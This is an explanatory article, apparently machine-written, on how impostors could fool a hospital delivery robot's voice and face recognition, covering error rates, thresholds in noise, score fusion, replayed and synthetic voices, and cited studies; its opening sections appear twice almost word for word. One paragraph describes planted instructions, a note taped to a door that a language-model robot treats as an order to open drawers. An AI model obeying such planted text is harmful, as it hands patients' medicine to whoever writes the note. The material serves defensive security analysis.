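# Impersonating a robot's authorised user in noisy real-world settings

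## What does it mean to impersonate a robot's authorised user?

A robot's authorised users are the people its owner or operator has permitted to give it certain commands. Someone else impersonates one of these users by trying to make the robot mistake them for that particular person. Robots that work among people often need to work out who is addressing them, and some do this by recognising a voice, a face, a body or a way of moving.

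For example, a hospital delivery robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to the wards, and a nurse, Daniel Reyes, is authorised to order it to open its drawer. At an enrolment session, the robot recorded his voice and face and stored a description of them, called a template. The robot is now in a corridor noisy with trolleys, alarms and conversation, and a visitor wants it to give her the medicine.

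The example is partly invented, because several robots that hospitals already use open their drawers by other means. Aethon's product page *ZenaRx Pharmacy Delivery Robot* describes a cabinet that staff unlock with a PIN and a fingerprint. The Relay robot can require a nurse's badge, according to Pharmacy Times' *Autonomous Service Robot Could Affect How Health Care Systems Deliver Medicine*. Dartmouth Health lets only designated staff open its robots' drawers, only in designated places, and keeps controlled substances off the robots. But researchers have also proposed face and voice checks for delivery robots, as *Privacy-preserving Robotic-based Multi-factor Authentication Scheme for Secure Automated Delivery System* (2024) notes in its review of earlier schemes. Some social robots already recognise people by face.

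### Who someone is, and what that person may order

To identify someone, a robot compares their voice or face with every template it holds and looks for the best match. Almohamade's University of Sheffield doctoral thesis, *Continuous Authentication of Users to Robotic Technologies Using Behavioural Biometrics* (2022), distinguishes closed-set from open-set identification. A closed-set system assumes that everyone it meets is enrolled, so it will identify a visitor as the enrolled user she most resembles. An open-set system can also report that nobody matches. The social robot in *Human-Inspired Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (2026) can do this. It checks a person's name and face, and creates a new user record if nothing matches.

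Verification is a single comparison. Somebody claims to be Reyes, and the robot compares that person with Reyes's template alone.

Authentication is the broader task of establishing that people are who they claim to be, whether by password, badge or biometrics. The standards use these words differently. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2021), the final draft of the international standard on biometric terms, classes verification and identification as "biometric recognition" and discourages "authentication" as a synonym for either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* reserves "verification" for checking that a person applying for an account holds the identity they claim.

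Authorisation determines what a person may order once the robot has established who they are. For example, Reyes may open the drawer for his own ward but may not change the robot's route or speed limits. The ISO/IEC draft likewise separates comparing templates from deciding to act on the result, and that decision can also use non-biometric information. A robot could recognise Reyes correctly and still refuse him because he is on the wrong floor, which is how Dartmouth's rule about designated places works.

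An impersonator attacks a robot's authentication and, if she succeeds, gains the user's authorisation. If the visitor passes as Reyes, she can order only what he can, so a hospital that does not let the robot supply opioids limits what she can gain. Some systems have no separate authorisation step. In a demonstration in *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions* (2026), a robot recognised a person from sound alone and then mentioned their taste for Japanese food, which it had stored from an earlier conversation. Disclosing a patient's prescriptions on recognition alone would be more serious than disclosing a food preference.

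### Counting the errors

A recogniser produces a score for how closely an observation resembles a template, and the operator sets a threshold above which the robot accepts the person. Two kinds of mistake follow. A false acceptance lets in the wrong person; a false rejection turns away the right one. As Almohamade writes them, the rates are

false acceptance rate = false acceptances ÷ (false acceptances + correct rejections)

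false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ (false rejections + correct acceptances)

The counts below are invented. Suppose Reyes addresses the robot 200 times. Other people claim his name 1,000 times without trying to sound like him, and the visitor plays a recording of his voice 50 times.

| Threshold | Reyes: accepted / rejected | False rejection rate | Others: accepted / rejected | False acceptance rate | Recording: accepted / rejected | Attacker acceptance rate |
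|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 196 / 4 | 2% | 80 / 920 | 8% | 46 / 4 | 92% |
| Middle | 190 / 10 | 5% | 50 / 950 | 5% | 45 / 5 | 90% |
| High | 170 / 30 | 15% | 10 / 990 | 1% | 40 / 10 | 80% |

At the middle threshold the two error rates are equal, so this system's equal error rate is 5%. Researchers like this measure because it summarises the trade-off between the two errors in one number, and lower is better. But it is calculated only from Reyes's attempts and those of people who were not trying to impersonate him, so it leaves out the recordings. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one removes four fifths of the ordinary false acceptances but only a ninth of the successful recordings, because I gave the recordings scores close to Reyes's.

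## What does it mean to impersonate a robot's authorised user?

A robot's authorised users are the people its owner or operator has permitted to give it certain commands. An impersonator is someone else who deliberately tries to make the robot mistake them for a particular authorised user. Robots that work among people often need to identify who is addressing them, and some do so by recognising a voice, face, body or way of moving.

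For example, a hospital robot might carry medicine from the pharmacy to the wards, and a nurse, Daniel Reyes, is authorised to order it to open its drawer. When he enrolled, the robot recorded his voice and face and stored a description of them, called a template. The robot is now in a corridor noisy with trolleys, alarms and conversation, and a visitor wants it to give her the medicine.

The example is partly invented, because several hospital robots open their drawers by other means. Aethon's product page, *ZenaRx Pharmacy Delivery Robot*, describes a cabinet that staff unlock with a PIN and a fingerprint. The Relay robot can require a nurse's badge, according to Pharmacy Times' *Autonomous Service Robot Could Affect How Health Care Systems Deliver Medicine*. Dartmouth Health lets only designated staff open its robots' drawers, and only in designated places, and it keeps controlled substances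 off the robots. But researchers have also proposed face and voice checks for delivery robots, according to the review of earlier schemes in *Privacy-preserving Robotic-based Multi-factor Authentication Scheme for Secure Automated Delivery System* (2024). Some social robots already recognise people by face.

### Who someone is, and what that person may order

To identify someone, a robot compares their voice or face with every template it holds and returns the best match. Almohamade's doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, *Continuous Authentication of Users to Robotic Technologies Using Behavioural Biometrics* (2022), distinguishes closed-set from open-set identification. A closed-set system assumes that everyone it meets is enrolled, so it will identify a visitor as whichever enrolled nurse she most resembles. An open-set system can also report no match. The social robot in *Human-Inspired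 Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (2026) can do this. It checks a person's name and face, and creates a new user record if nothing matches.

Verification is a single comparison. Somebody claims to be Reyes, and the robot compares that person with Reyes's template alone.

Authentication is the broader task of establishing that people are who they claim to be, whether by password, badge or physical trait. The standards use these terms differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2021), the final draft of the international standard on biometric terms, puts verification and identification under "biometric recognition" and discourages "authentication" as a synonym for either. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reserves "verification" for checking that a person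 applying for an account holds the identity they claim.

Authorisation determines what a person may order a robot to do once it has established who they are. Reyes might be allowed to open the drawer for his own ward but not to change the robot's route or speed limits. The ISO/IEC draft likewise separates the comparison of templates from the decision to act on the result, which can also use non-biometric information. A robot could recognise Reyes correctly and still refuse him because he is on the wrong floor, much as Dartmouth's rule about designated places would require.

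An impersonator attacks authentication and, if she succeeds, gains the user's authorisation. If the visitor passes as Reyes, she can order everything he can but nothing more, so a hospital that keeps opioids off the robot limits what she can gain. Some systems have no visible authorisation step. In a demonstration in *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions* (2026), a robot identified a person from sound alone and then mentioned that person's taste for Japanese food, which it had stored from an earlier conversation. Recognising the person was enough for the robot to disclose the information. Disclosing a taste in food does little harm, but disclosing a patient's prescriptions could do more.

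### Counting the errors

A recogniser produces a score for how closely an observation resembles a template, and the operator sets a threshold above which the robot accepts the person. Two kinds of mistake follow. A false acceptance lets in the wrong person; a false rejection turns away the right one. Almohamade gives the rates as:

false acceptance rate = false acceptances ÷ (false acceptances + correct rejections)

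false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ (false rejections + correct acceptances)

Suppose Reyes addresses the robot 200 times, other people claim to be him 1,000 times without trying to sound like him, and the visitor plays a recording of his voice 50 times. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Reyes: accepted / rejected | False rejection rate | Others: accepted / rejected | False acceptance rate | Recording: accepted / rejected | Attacker acceptance rate |
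|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 196 / 4 | 2% | 80 / 920 | 8% | 46 / 4 | 92% |
| Middle | 190 / 10 | 5% | 50 / 950 | 5% | 45 / 5 | 90% |
| High | 170 / 30 | 15% | 10 / 990 | 1% | 40 / 10 | 80% |

The two error rates are equal at the middle threshold, so this system's equal error rate is 5%. The figure is popular because it summarises the trade-off in one number. But it is based only on attempts by Reyes and by people who were not trying to pass as him, so it leaves out the recordings. Raising the threshold from middle to high removes four fifths of the ordinary false acceptances but only a ninth of the successful recordings, because the example assumes that a good recording scores nearly as high as Reyes himself. Experiments are needed to find out how high real copies score.

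NIST's authentication guideline for US government online services treats the two kinds of impostor separately (Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2025). It requires that a biometric system accept no more than one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate the user. For impostors who present a forged or copied trait, the recommended limit is 7%, which is 700 times as high. The guideline does not cover robots, but its separate limits show that a low false acceptance rate is not a measure of resistance to forgery.

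NIST observes that operators usually set the threshold high, because a genuine user who fails can try again. Noise gives them a reason to lower it. In the corridor, the alarms reduce Reyes's scores and he has to repeat himself, so the hospital may lower the threshold until he stops complaining. That would make it easier for the visitor to be accepted as Reyes, even if the visitor did nothing differently.

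Retries also help a stranger get in. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, ten independent attempts give her a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, of being accepted at least once. The real figure would usually be lower, because one person's attempts resemble each other. To limit retries, NIST imposes a delay after five consecutive failures, or after ten if the system also checks for forgeries. Identification raises the risk in a similar way. If the robot searches 50 nurses' templates and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, a stranger has about a 40% chance of matching at least one nurse.

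### What the impostor has

Almohamade divides attackers into those who make no effort and those who do, and adds that the second group's prospects depend on their resources, their time and their knowledge of the victim and the system. For the visitor in the corridor, that gives a rough ladder:

1. She has nothing, and speaks to the robot in her own voice. This is the zero-effort impostor of the standard tests. All 28 continuous-authentication systems in Almohamade's review had faced such impostors; only eight had faced anyone who was trying.
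2. She has watched Reyes at work. She knows his name, the phrases he uses with the robot and how he stands and walks, and she can rehearse them, as impostors did in Almohamade's own experiments.
3. She has recordings: a minute of his speech on her phone, or his photograph. Playing or showing these to the robot's sensors is a presentation attack, and it takes no understanding of how the recogniser works. Recordings are also the raw material for a synthetic voice.
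4. She has his template, stolen from the robot or from a server. With a copy of the recogniser she can test forgeries against it at home, as often as she likes, where no limit on retries applies. If she can also write to the database, she can replace his template with her own and then approach the robot as herself.
5. She gets feedback. The robot displays a score, or merely announces that it does not recognise her, and she adjusts the forgery and tries again.

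The order is only approximate, because feedback can accompany any of the other advantages. Someone with a poor recording and fifty tries may do better than someone with a good recording and one try. An attacker acceptance rate means little unless the report describes what the attackers had and how many times they could try.

One kind of impostor does not fit on the ladder because the victim helps her. Reyes is busy, and a colleague who lacks his permissions needs the drawer open, so he records the command for her or stands in front of the camera while she gives the order. She gets better material than a thief could collect, and Reyes will not report her. This is still impersonation, because the hospital grants the permission and Reyes has no right to lend it. Almohamade notes that workers may already bypass or abuse the passwords and identity cards that control factory robots. Besides theft,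 the risks there include people operating machines they are not trained to use.

### Attacks in which nobody poses as the user

The visitor could get the medicine without resembling Reyes at all. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid robot security, describes attackers who insert themselves into the messages passing between a robot's components and take over its controls. Researchers have demonstrated takeovers on real robots. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) distinguishes nearby attackers, who manipulate what the robot hears and sees, from network attackers, who intercept, alter or replay its communications. If the command to open the drawer arrives over a hijacked radio link, the robot never compares anyone with a template. A better voice recogniser would not stop this attack, and encrypting the link would still leave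 the robot open to commands played from a loudspeaker in the corridor.

Planted instructions are a different route again. A robot that uses a language model to interpret its surroundings may read a note taped to a door, saying that all drawers must be opened for inspection, and treat the text as an order. The author of the note has not passed as Reyes; the robot has failed to distinguish something it read from something a user told it. (Elsayed's term "command injection" refers to tampering with the control messages sent to a robot's motors, which belongs with the hijacked link.)

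Some cases are borderline. In what NIST calls an injection attack, an attacker feeds a forged video of Reyes into the software behind the camera. The attacker is posing as Reyes, but needs access to the robot's software and doesn't have to deal with the corridor's noise and light. Elsayed reports that many voice assistants obey any voice that speaks the right words. A replayed command works on such a device without defeating any identity check.

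### How a robot differs from a phone

Much of what engineers know about biometric security comes from handheld devices. A thief who wants to fool a phone's face recognition must first get hold of the phone, and NIST accepts biometrics only in combination with a physical object of this kind. A delivery robot comes to the visitor, so an impostor does not have to get hold of it first. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less", meaning that they work outside secured areas and anyone can walk up to them.

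The robot's sensing is also worse than a phone's. A phone's owner holds the camera at arm's length and looks into it, but the robot may have to recognise Reyes from several metres away while both of them are moving, and its motors and fans are closer to its microphones than he is. These conditions may affect the visitor less, because she chooses when to approach, and a loudspeaker held against the microphone may deliver a cleaner version of Reyes's voice than he can from across the corridor.

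When bystanders are present, a robot must work out which person gave the order, a problem phones seldom have. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) reports tests of the robot's face recognition with up to four people at different positions and angles in view. Recognition took 1.9 seconds on average, long enough for someone to walk two metres. If the robot sees the real Reyes but hears the visitor, it may attribute her order to him, even though she has forged nothing. NIST addresses a milder version of this problem on phones. A front camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else, so the guideline requires a deliberate act, such as pressing a button, to show that the person meant to authenticate.

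Work with a robot can also go on for hours, and a check at the start of a shift becomes less reliable evidence of who is present over time. Almohamade describes the "lunchtime attack", in which an intruder takes over after the real user has stepped away. Asking for a password every few minutes is impractical for someone in protective gloves. The thesis instead develops continuous authentication, which keeps checking the user's behaviour during the task. Researchers sometimes measure such systems by the average number of actions an impostor completes before being locked out.

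That number needs careful reading when the actions are physical. Surve and colleagues warn that breaches of humanoids can have "direct and immediate physical consequences", and Elsayed makes the same point about robots that assist older and disabled people. A system that detects the visitor on her third command may score well, but she already has the medicine if her first command was to open the drawer.

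## Does recognising people well in noise protect a robot from impostors?

Recognising people well in noise does not by itself protect a robot from impostors. A robot that tolerates noise still accepts Reyes when alarms drown out half his words or a mask hides his mouth. To resist impostors, it must also refuse the visitor even when part of the evidence points to Reyes. Engineers can improve noise tolerance without affecting resistance to impostors, and some common ways of coping with noise weaken that resistance.

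### From the sensor to the decision

A robot starts by picking one person's voice and face out of everything its sensors record, and noise from its own body makes this harder. In *Cognitive architecture aided by working-memory for self-supervised multi-modal humans recognition*, Gonzalez-Billandon, Belgiovine and colleagues (2021) worked with iCub, a child-sized humanoid with noisy fans in its head. Its recordings of people talking had a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 decibels, meaning the speech had about eight times the power of the noise. The faces it captured averaged about 32 by 57 pixels, and the people wore masks.

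*A real-time and unsupervised face Re-Identification system for Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes the TERESA robot's face system, which evens out the contrast of each image and ignores any face it has tracked for less than about a second. Most false detections vanish within a few frames, so this minimum tracking time removes them with little computation, but it would not remove a photograph that somebody holds steady.

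Next, a neural network converts the cleaned image or sound into a list of numbers, often called an embedding. TERESA's embedding of each face has 4,096 numbers. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. Much of a system's tolerance of noise comes from this step, because the network learns to ignore whatever varies between recordings of the same person. This may also help an impostor, because a network that has learned to ignore echo and muffling could also ignore those a loudspeaker adds to a recording of Reyes.

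The robot then compares the new list with its templates. TERESA keeps many past images of each person and counts how many lie within a set distance of the new one. It picks the person with the most images within that distance, provided there are enough; otherwise it registers a new person. After a match, it adds the new image to that person's record. Wang and colleagues point out that a false match therefore contaminates the record and makes later matches against it less trustworthy. If the visitor passed as Reyes once, her face would become part of his template and her next attempt would be easier.

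A robot with both a microphone and a camera also has to combine their results. According to *SSAVSV* (2025), the traditional method is to run separate face and voice systems and merge their scores, which proved more accurate than using either system alone.

Finally, the robot decides who spoke. *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026) gives the simplest form of the open-set rule, which is to find the enrolled speaker with the highest score, accept that speaker if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise label the speech as coming from nobody on the list. A closed-set system has no threshold step, so it always names an enrolled speaker, however accurate its other steps are.

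### Six people and a noisy kitchen

Okitani and Hagiwara's recent *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions* shows that a robot can identify people with high accuracy in noise yet have no way to refuse anyone. They tested the method on recordings of six people in their twenties before demonstrating it on a robot that remembered a person's taste for Japanese food.

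Each person gave a self-introduction of about three minutes, three times, from roughly a metre away. Okitani and Hagiwara trained the method on the first recording and used the second, made under the same conditions, as an easy test. For the third, people changed clothes, put on headphones or turned their bodies. The researchers cut every recording into 18 ten-second clips and took one video frame, the sound and an automatic transcript from each. Pretrained networks turned these into embeddings, which a statistical step compressed to four numbers per channel.

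The method had no information about who was in each clip or how many people there were. It started with each of the 108 training clips in its own group, then merged similar groups. It ended with six groups in six of the ten runs and seven in the other four.

The eight test conditions were every combination of changed appearance, added noise and damaged transcripts, including none of them. The noise was a kitchen recording mixed in at 10 decibels, and each word in a damaged transcript had a 0.3 probability of being deleted or replaced. Accuracy averaged 0.89 over the eight conditions. It was 0.98 with no changes, 0.97 with noise, 0.98 with damaged transcripts and 0.97 with both. Changed appearance lowered accuracy more, to 0.85 alone, 0.85 with damaged transcripts, 0.75 with noise and 0.76 with both. A standard clustering method averaged 0.88, but it had the advantage of being given the number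 of people, which was six.

Okitani and Hagiwara also repeated the identification with some of the channels switched off:

| Condition | Image alone | Voice alone | Words alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Changed appearance | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen noise | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Damaged transcript | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
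| All changes | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Guessing at random among six people would score 0.17, so the words contributed almost nothing. In kitchen noise, voice alone scored 0.53, the image alone 0.98, and all three channels together 0.97. The system coped with noise because the camera was unaffected by it. When Okitani and Hagiwara raised the noise to about three times the power of the speech (−5 decibels), accuracy from voice fell to 0.34, while accuracy from all three channels was 0.98.

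A visitor who could copy Reyes's appearance would therefore have attacked the channel that was doing nearly all the work. Nobody tried this. Everyone in the tests was enrolled, so the study contains no strangers and no impostors. It has no rejection option either. To identify a new clip, the method chooses the person p with the largest value of

log P(image | p) + log P(words | p) + log P(sound | p)

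where each term measures how well the observation fits what the method has learned about that person. The rule has no minimum. Suppose that enrolled people usually total about −10 on this scale, and that the visitor totals −40 for Reyes, −45 for one colleague and −52 for another (invented figures). She fits nobody, and the robot identifies her as Reyes. The method does have something like an answer of "none of them" while it is learning, since it can put a clip that fits no existing group into a new one, but it loses this option when it moves on to identification.

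All of this is acceptable in a robot that only remembers what people like to eat. Okitani and Hagiwara aimed to personalise a household robot's service, where a wrong guess does little harm. They also note that they had only six participants and added the noise artificially. The robot demonstration involved only two people, identified once from an image and once from about five seconds of sound. The study did not test whether the same rule could safely control access to a hospital drawer.

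### Adding strangers to the test

Several other studies have tested people who were not enrolled, and the results are much less reassuring. One, by Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues, used the robot iCub, which refereed a guessing game for 12 people in groups of three and recorded their faces and voices as they played. The players came back a few days later for new recordings, joined by four people who had never met the robot. The researchers used networks that others had trained on large public collections, and set thresholds to balance recognising the players against rejecting the newcomers.

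With faces, the system recognised 55% of the players' samples and rejected 73% of the strangers'. With voices, it recognised 30.3% and rejected 37.5%, so it mistook most of the strangers' clips for players', even though none of the four strangers was trying to sound like anyone else. The voice rejection rate is based on only 24 one-second clips, six from each stranger, of which the system rejected nine.

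The researchers then trained new classifiers on iCub's own recordings. Accuracy rose to 72% for faces and 65% for voices, which Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues present as an argument for letting robots learn from their own experience. That is a good argument when the task is recognising players, but the robot lost its ability to classify someone as unknown. The new face classifier could answer only with one of the 12 players' names, and the voice classifier had just one further option, the noise of the robot's fan. A stranger therefore had to be classified as a player or as fan noise.

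A rejection option helps only if the threshold suits the conditions. As an illustration, suppose that each speaker's scores on a voice recogniser follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a quiet room, Reyes averages 4, strangers average 0, and the visitor, who has practised imitating him, averages 1. With the threshold at 2, the robot rejects Reyes 2.3% of the time and accepts strangers 2.3% of the time. It accepts the visitor on 15.9% of her attempts.

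The trolleys and alarms then lower Reyes's average to 2.5. The hospital can leave the threshold where it is or reduce it:

| Situation | Threshold | Reyes rejected | Strangers accepted | Imitator accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Noise, threshold unchanged | 2 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Noise, errors made equal | 1.25 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 40.1% |
| Noise, Reyes's old rejection rate restored | 0.5 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 69.1% |

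If staff insist that the robot work as smoothly in the corridor as it did in the quiet room, the imitator's chances rise from about one in six to more than two in three, even though her imitation has not improved. A test that measured only how often the robot recognised Reyes would count the last row as a complete success.

The example assumes that noise lowers Reyes's scores but not the imitator's, which is plausible if she walks up to the microphone. If noise reduced her average in the same proportion as his, to 0.625, she would still pass 55% of the time at the lowest threshold. A better imitation would not need noise to pass. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) models a forgery's score as lying between a stranger's and the real user's. The imitator in this example is a quarter of the way from a stranger's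 score to Reyes's. The forged faces and fingerprints in the study ranged, on average, from 8% to 91% of the way, and a forgery at 91% would pass this example's original threshold about 95% of the time.

Real recognisers face the same choice when images get worse. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, studied searches of the kind that police make, in which an investigator has a poor image of a face and does not know whether that person is in the database. They used police photographs of nearly 13,000 men and a recogniser designed for low-quality images. On clear photographs, a fixed threshold recognised about 99% or more of the enrolled people and accepted at most 0.3% of the others. They then shrank the test images to 14 by 14 pixels, enlarged them again and compared three rules:

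| Rule | Enrolled people recognised | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold set on clear images | 0.6–1.7% | about 0% |
| Reset the threshold for the degraded images | 63–72% | 28–38% |
| Require ten versions of the recogniser to agree | 28–46% | 2–3% |

The ranges cover databases of different sizes. With the threshold unchanged, the system kept strangers out but recognised too few enrolled people to be useful. Resetting the threshold let in roughly a third of strangers. It also required the researchers to know in advance how bad the images would be, information a robot in a corridor would not have. When the system accepted an enrolled person at the reset threshold, it gave the right name only 66–84% of the time, so a robot could give one nurse another's permissions.

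Pangelinan and colleagues proposed the agreement rule, which needs no threshold. Ten copies of the recogniser, trained from different starting points, each return a best match, and the system accepts the person only if all ten matches are the same. Every copy tends to rank an enrolled person's true match first, whereas different copies match a stranger to different people. When all ten agreed on an enrolled person, they were right at least 97% of the time. On the worst images, however, a hospital using the rule would reject more than half of its genuine users. I also expect the rule to do little against forgery, since all ten copies should match a good photograph of Reyes to Reyes. This is a guess, because the study tested only ordinary strangers.

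The right threshold also depends on the number of users. *HyVox* (2026), a low-power voice system, was tested on simulated guests in households of different sizes. Its equal error rate for rejecting guests was 5.5% with two members enrolled and 13.2% with 20. If the system kept its two-member threshold after 18 more people enrolled, it would admit 32.1% of guests, up from 5.5%. The figure would have been about 43% if each extra template had given a guest an independent chance of matching, so the templates overlap somewhat.

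*ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) identifies people from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals, which requires neither sound nor light. Given a minute of data, the system picked the right person out of 154 about 85% of the time. Bhatia and colleagues then retrained it without 31 of those people and tested whether its confidence scores could be used to detect them as strangers. When a random recording of an enrolled person was compared with a random recording of a stranger, the system was more confident about the enrolled person only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that this is too weak for a system that controls access on its own, and suggest using it to draw up a shortlist for a stronger check. Wi-Fi identification can also be unreliable in a new room. In a second dataset, models trained in two rooms got only 14–28% of recordings completely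 right in a third.

### When the robot stops listening

Okitani and Hagiwara gave image, words and sound equal weight and found that the noisy sound slightly reduced accuracy. They suggest giving unreliable channels less weight. Others are working on this, and *Missing-Token Prompted Reliability-Aware Fusion for Robust Polyglot Speaker Identification* (2026) cites a 2026 competition on identifying speakers when a channel is missing.

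Farhadipour, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multimodal Person Recognition*, built a system that uses face, voice and upper-body movement, and tested it on webcam conversations involving 1,429 people. For each channel, a small network estimates a confidence c between 0 and 1. One part of the system then averages the channels' predictions, p, using the squares of these confidences as weights:

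combined prediction = (c²_face × p_face + c²_voice × p_voice + c²_motion × p_motion) ÷ (c²_face + c²_voice + c²_motion)

Squaring the confidences widens the gap between good and bad channels. If the system has a confidence of 0.9 in the face and 0.3 in the voice, and no movement data, the face gets 90% of the weight.

The system recognises enrolled people very well. Its accuracy was 99.51% with face, voice and movement together, 99.11% with face and voice, 96.42% with the face alone and 96.13% with the voice alone. When Farhadipour and colleagues removed the system's components piece by piece, removing the confidence estimates lowered accuracy the most, by 6.8 percentage points. Movement alone reached 73.53%, though a separate test suggests that some of this accuracy had little to do with the person. A movement-only model was right 99.93% of the time when the training and test clips came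 from the same conversation, but about 68% of the time when they came from different ones. The researchers attribute the difference to factors such as camera angle and speaking style. Everyone in these tests was enrolled, and the system always chooses one of the 1,429 enrolled people.

An impostor can benefit from the same weighting. Suppose each channel produces a score, positive if it supports the claim "this is Reyes" and negative if it counts against it, and the robot accepts the claim if the scores add up to more than zero. The visitor shows the camera a good forgery of Reyes's face, which adds 6, but speaks in her own voice, which subtracts 3. The total is +3, so the drawer opens, even though the robot had good evidence that the speaker was somebody else.

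That was in a quiet room. If the corridor is so noisy that the robot ignores the voice, her total rises to 6 because the only evidence against her is gone. Confidence weighting has the same effect, but gradually. Her two numbers average 1.5 with equal weights and 5.1 with the 90% and 10% weights above. She can also make the noise herself, for example by bringing a noisy trolley, and so influence which channel the robot disregards.

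Experiments with faces and fingerprints show that one forged trait can outweigh a mismatch in another. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) reports a simulation based on real matching scores from 517 people. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the combined system accepted only one ordinary impostor in 1,000. The researchers then simulated a perfect copy of one trait by replacing the impostor's score for that trait with a genuine user's, leaving her other score unchanged. She got in 10% of the time with a copied face and about 70% of the time with a copied fingerprint. The rule for combining scores was based on data from ordinary impostors, who hardly ever have a matching fingerprint, so it treated a match as nearly conclusive.

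The obvious defence is to require every channel to match. In the illustrative example, the visitor's voice scores −3, so she fails whatever her forged face scores. She now has to forge both the face and the voice. Noise no longer helps her by drowning out her voice, because a voice the robot cannot hear counts as a failed match.

Requiring both face and voice to pass makes the robot reject Reyes more often. Suppose that face and voice recognition each behave like the recogniser in the threshold example, and that their errors are independent. In a quiet room, the robot rejects him 4.5% of the time, up from 2.3% with one channel. In the noisy corridor, his voice fails 30.9% of the time, and the robot rejects him 32.4% of the time. A visitor whose forged face always passes would get in 2.3% of the time using her own voice and 15.9% of the time imitating his. But if the robot turns away about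 a third of genuine requests, the hospital will be tempted to relax the voice threshold. Lowering it to 0.5 would return Reyes's voice failures to the quiet-room rate, but the visitor would then get in 30.9% of the time using her own voice and 69.1% of the time imitating his.

Biggio and colleagues ran into this cost in an experiment with real forgeries, including printed photographs, videos shown on a phone, and fingers moulded from materials such as gelatin. They adjusted each rule so that it rejected 2% of genuine users, and then compared how many impostors it accepted:

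| Rule | Ordinary impostors | Forged face, own fingerprint | Forged fingerprint, own face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two scores | 0.0% | 15.3% | 23.2% |
| Both must match | 3.8% | 9.3% | 53.5% |

Requiring both face and fingerprint to match reduced the success of forged faces but more than doubled that of forged fingerprints. To keep rejections of genuine users down to 2%, the rule had to accept a low score for either trait, and many impostors' own faces then passed. The results for forgeries varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 14 to 26 percentage points. The rule also applied one threshold to both traits, and separate thresholds might have worked better. None of the ten rules compared stopped both kinds of forgery. Even one trained on simulated attacks accepted 17.9% of the forged fingerprints and 19.1% of the forged faces.

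So an all-must-match rule protects the drawer only if the hospital accepts the extra rejections or reduces them without lowering the threshold. For example, the robot could ask Reyes to come closer and repeat himself. If his attempts were independent, a second try at the original threshold would cut his voice rejections in the noisy corridor from 30.9% to 9.5%. But the visitor would also get a second try, which would raise her chance of passing the voice check by imitation from 15.9% to 29.2%.

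## How well do forged voices work in noisy rooms?

Forged voices work well enough in ordinary rooms that a robot should not open a drawer based on a voice alone. The best detectors catch most synthetic speech delivered as a computer file. They miss more of it when someone plays it through a loudspeaker in an unfamiliar room, and a plain recording of the real user is even harder to catch. Mild background noise matters less than the loudspeaker and the room. These results come from phones, laptops and smart-speaker microphones, so they only partly apply to robots.

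### Four ways to sound like Reyes

The visitor could imitate Reyes's pitch, accent and rhythm herself. Liveness detection cannot stop her, because a living person is speaking. Only the comparison with Reyes's template can. *MagLive* (2024), which describes a liveness check for smartphones, states that the best voice authentication systems resist human mimicry. It offers only weak evidence for this, because it cites earlier work and then turns to attacks that use loudspeakers.

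A replayed recording contains Reyes's real voice, so the template comparison favours the visitor, but the equipment leaves traces. A loudspeaker strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and sends sound into the room in a different pattern from a human mouth. The recording may also contain hiss, the echo of the room where she made it, or joins between words taken from different sentences. Because a clean recording has few of these flaws, *ReMASC* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2019) recommends that detectors concentrate on the playback.

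With synthetic speech, an attacker doesn't need to record Reyes saying the right words. A text-to-speech program can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio and read out any sentence in it. Voice conversion changes someone else's speech to sound like Reyes. Both can leave small irregularities in the sound, often from the last stage of the program, which builds the waveform. These irregularities are becoming a less reliable sign of forgery, because some audio compression programs now use similar neural networks and leave similar irregularities in genuine speech.

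Attackers can also add faint, specially computed disturbances to a sound file to mislead a recogniser. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that these often stop working once the sound has travelled through air. Cloned voices don't depend on such fine detail, and they work even if the attacker knows nothing about the recogniser.

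### What the room does to the evidence

A detector needs to know whether a mouth or a loudspeaker produced a sound, but the microphone also captures the effect of the room. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, write the captured sound at each frequency as a product of the speech, the source and the path through the air. In decibels, the three add up:

captured level = speech + effect of mouth or loudspeaker + effect of path

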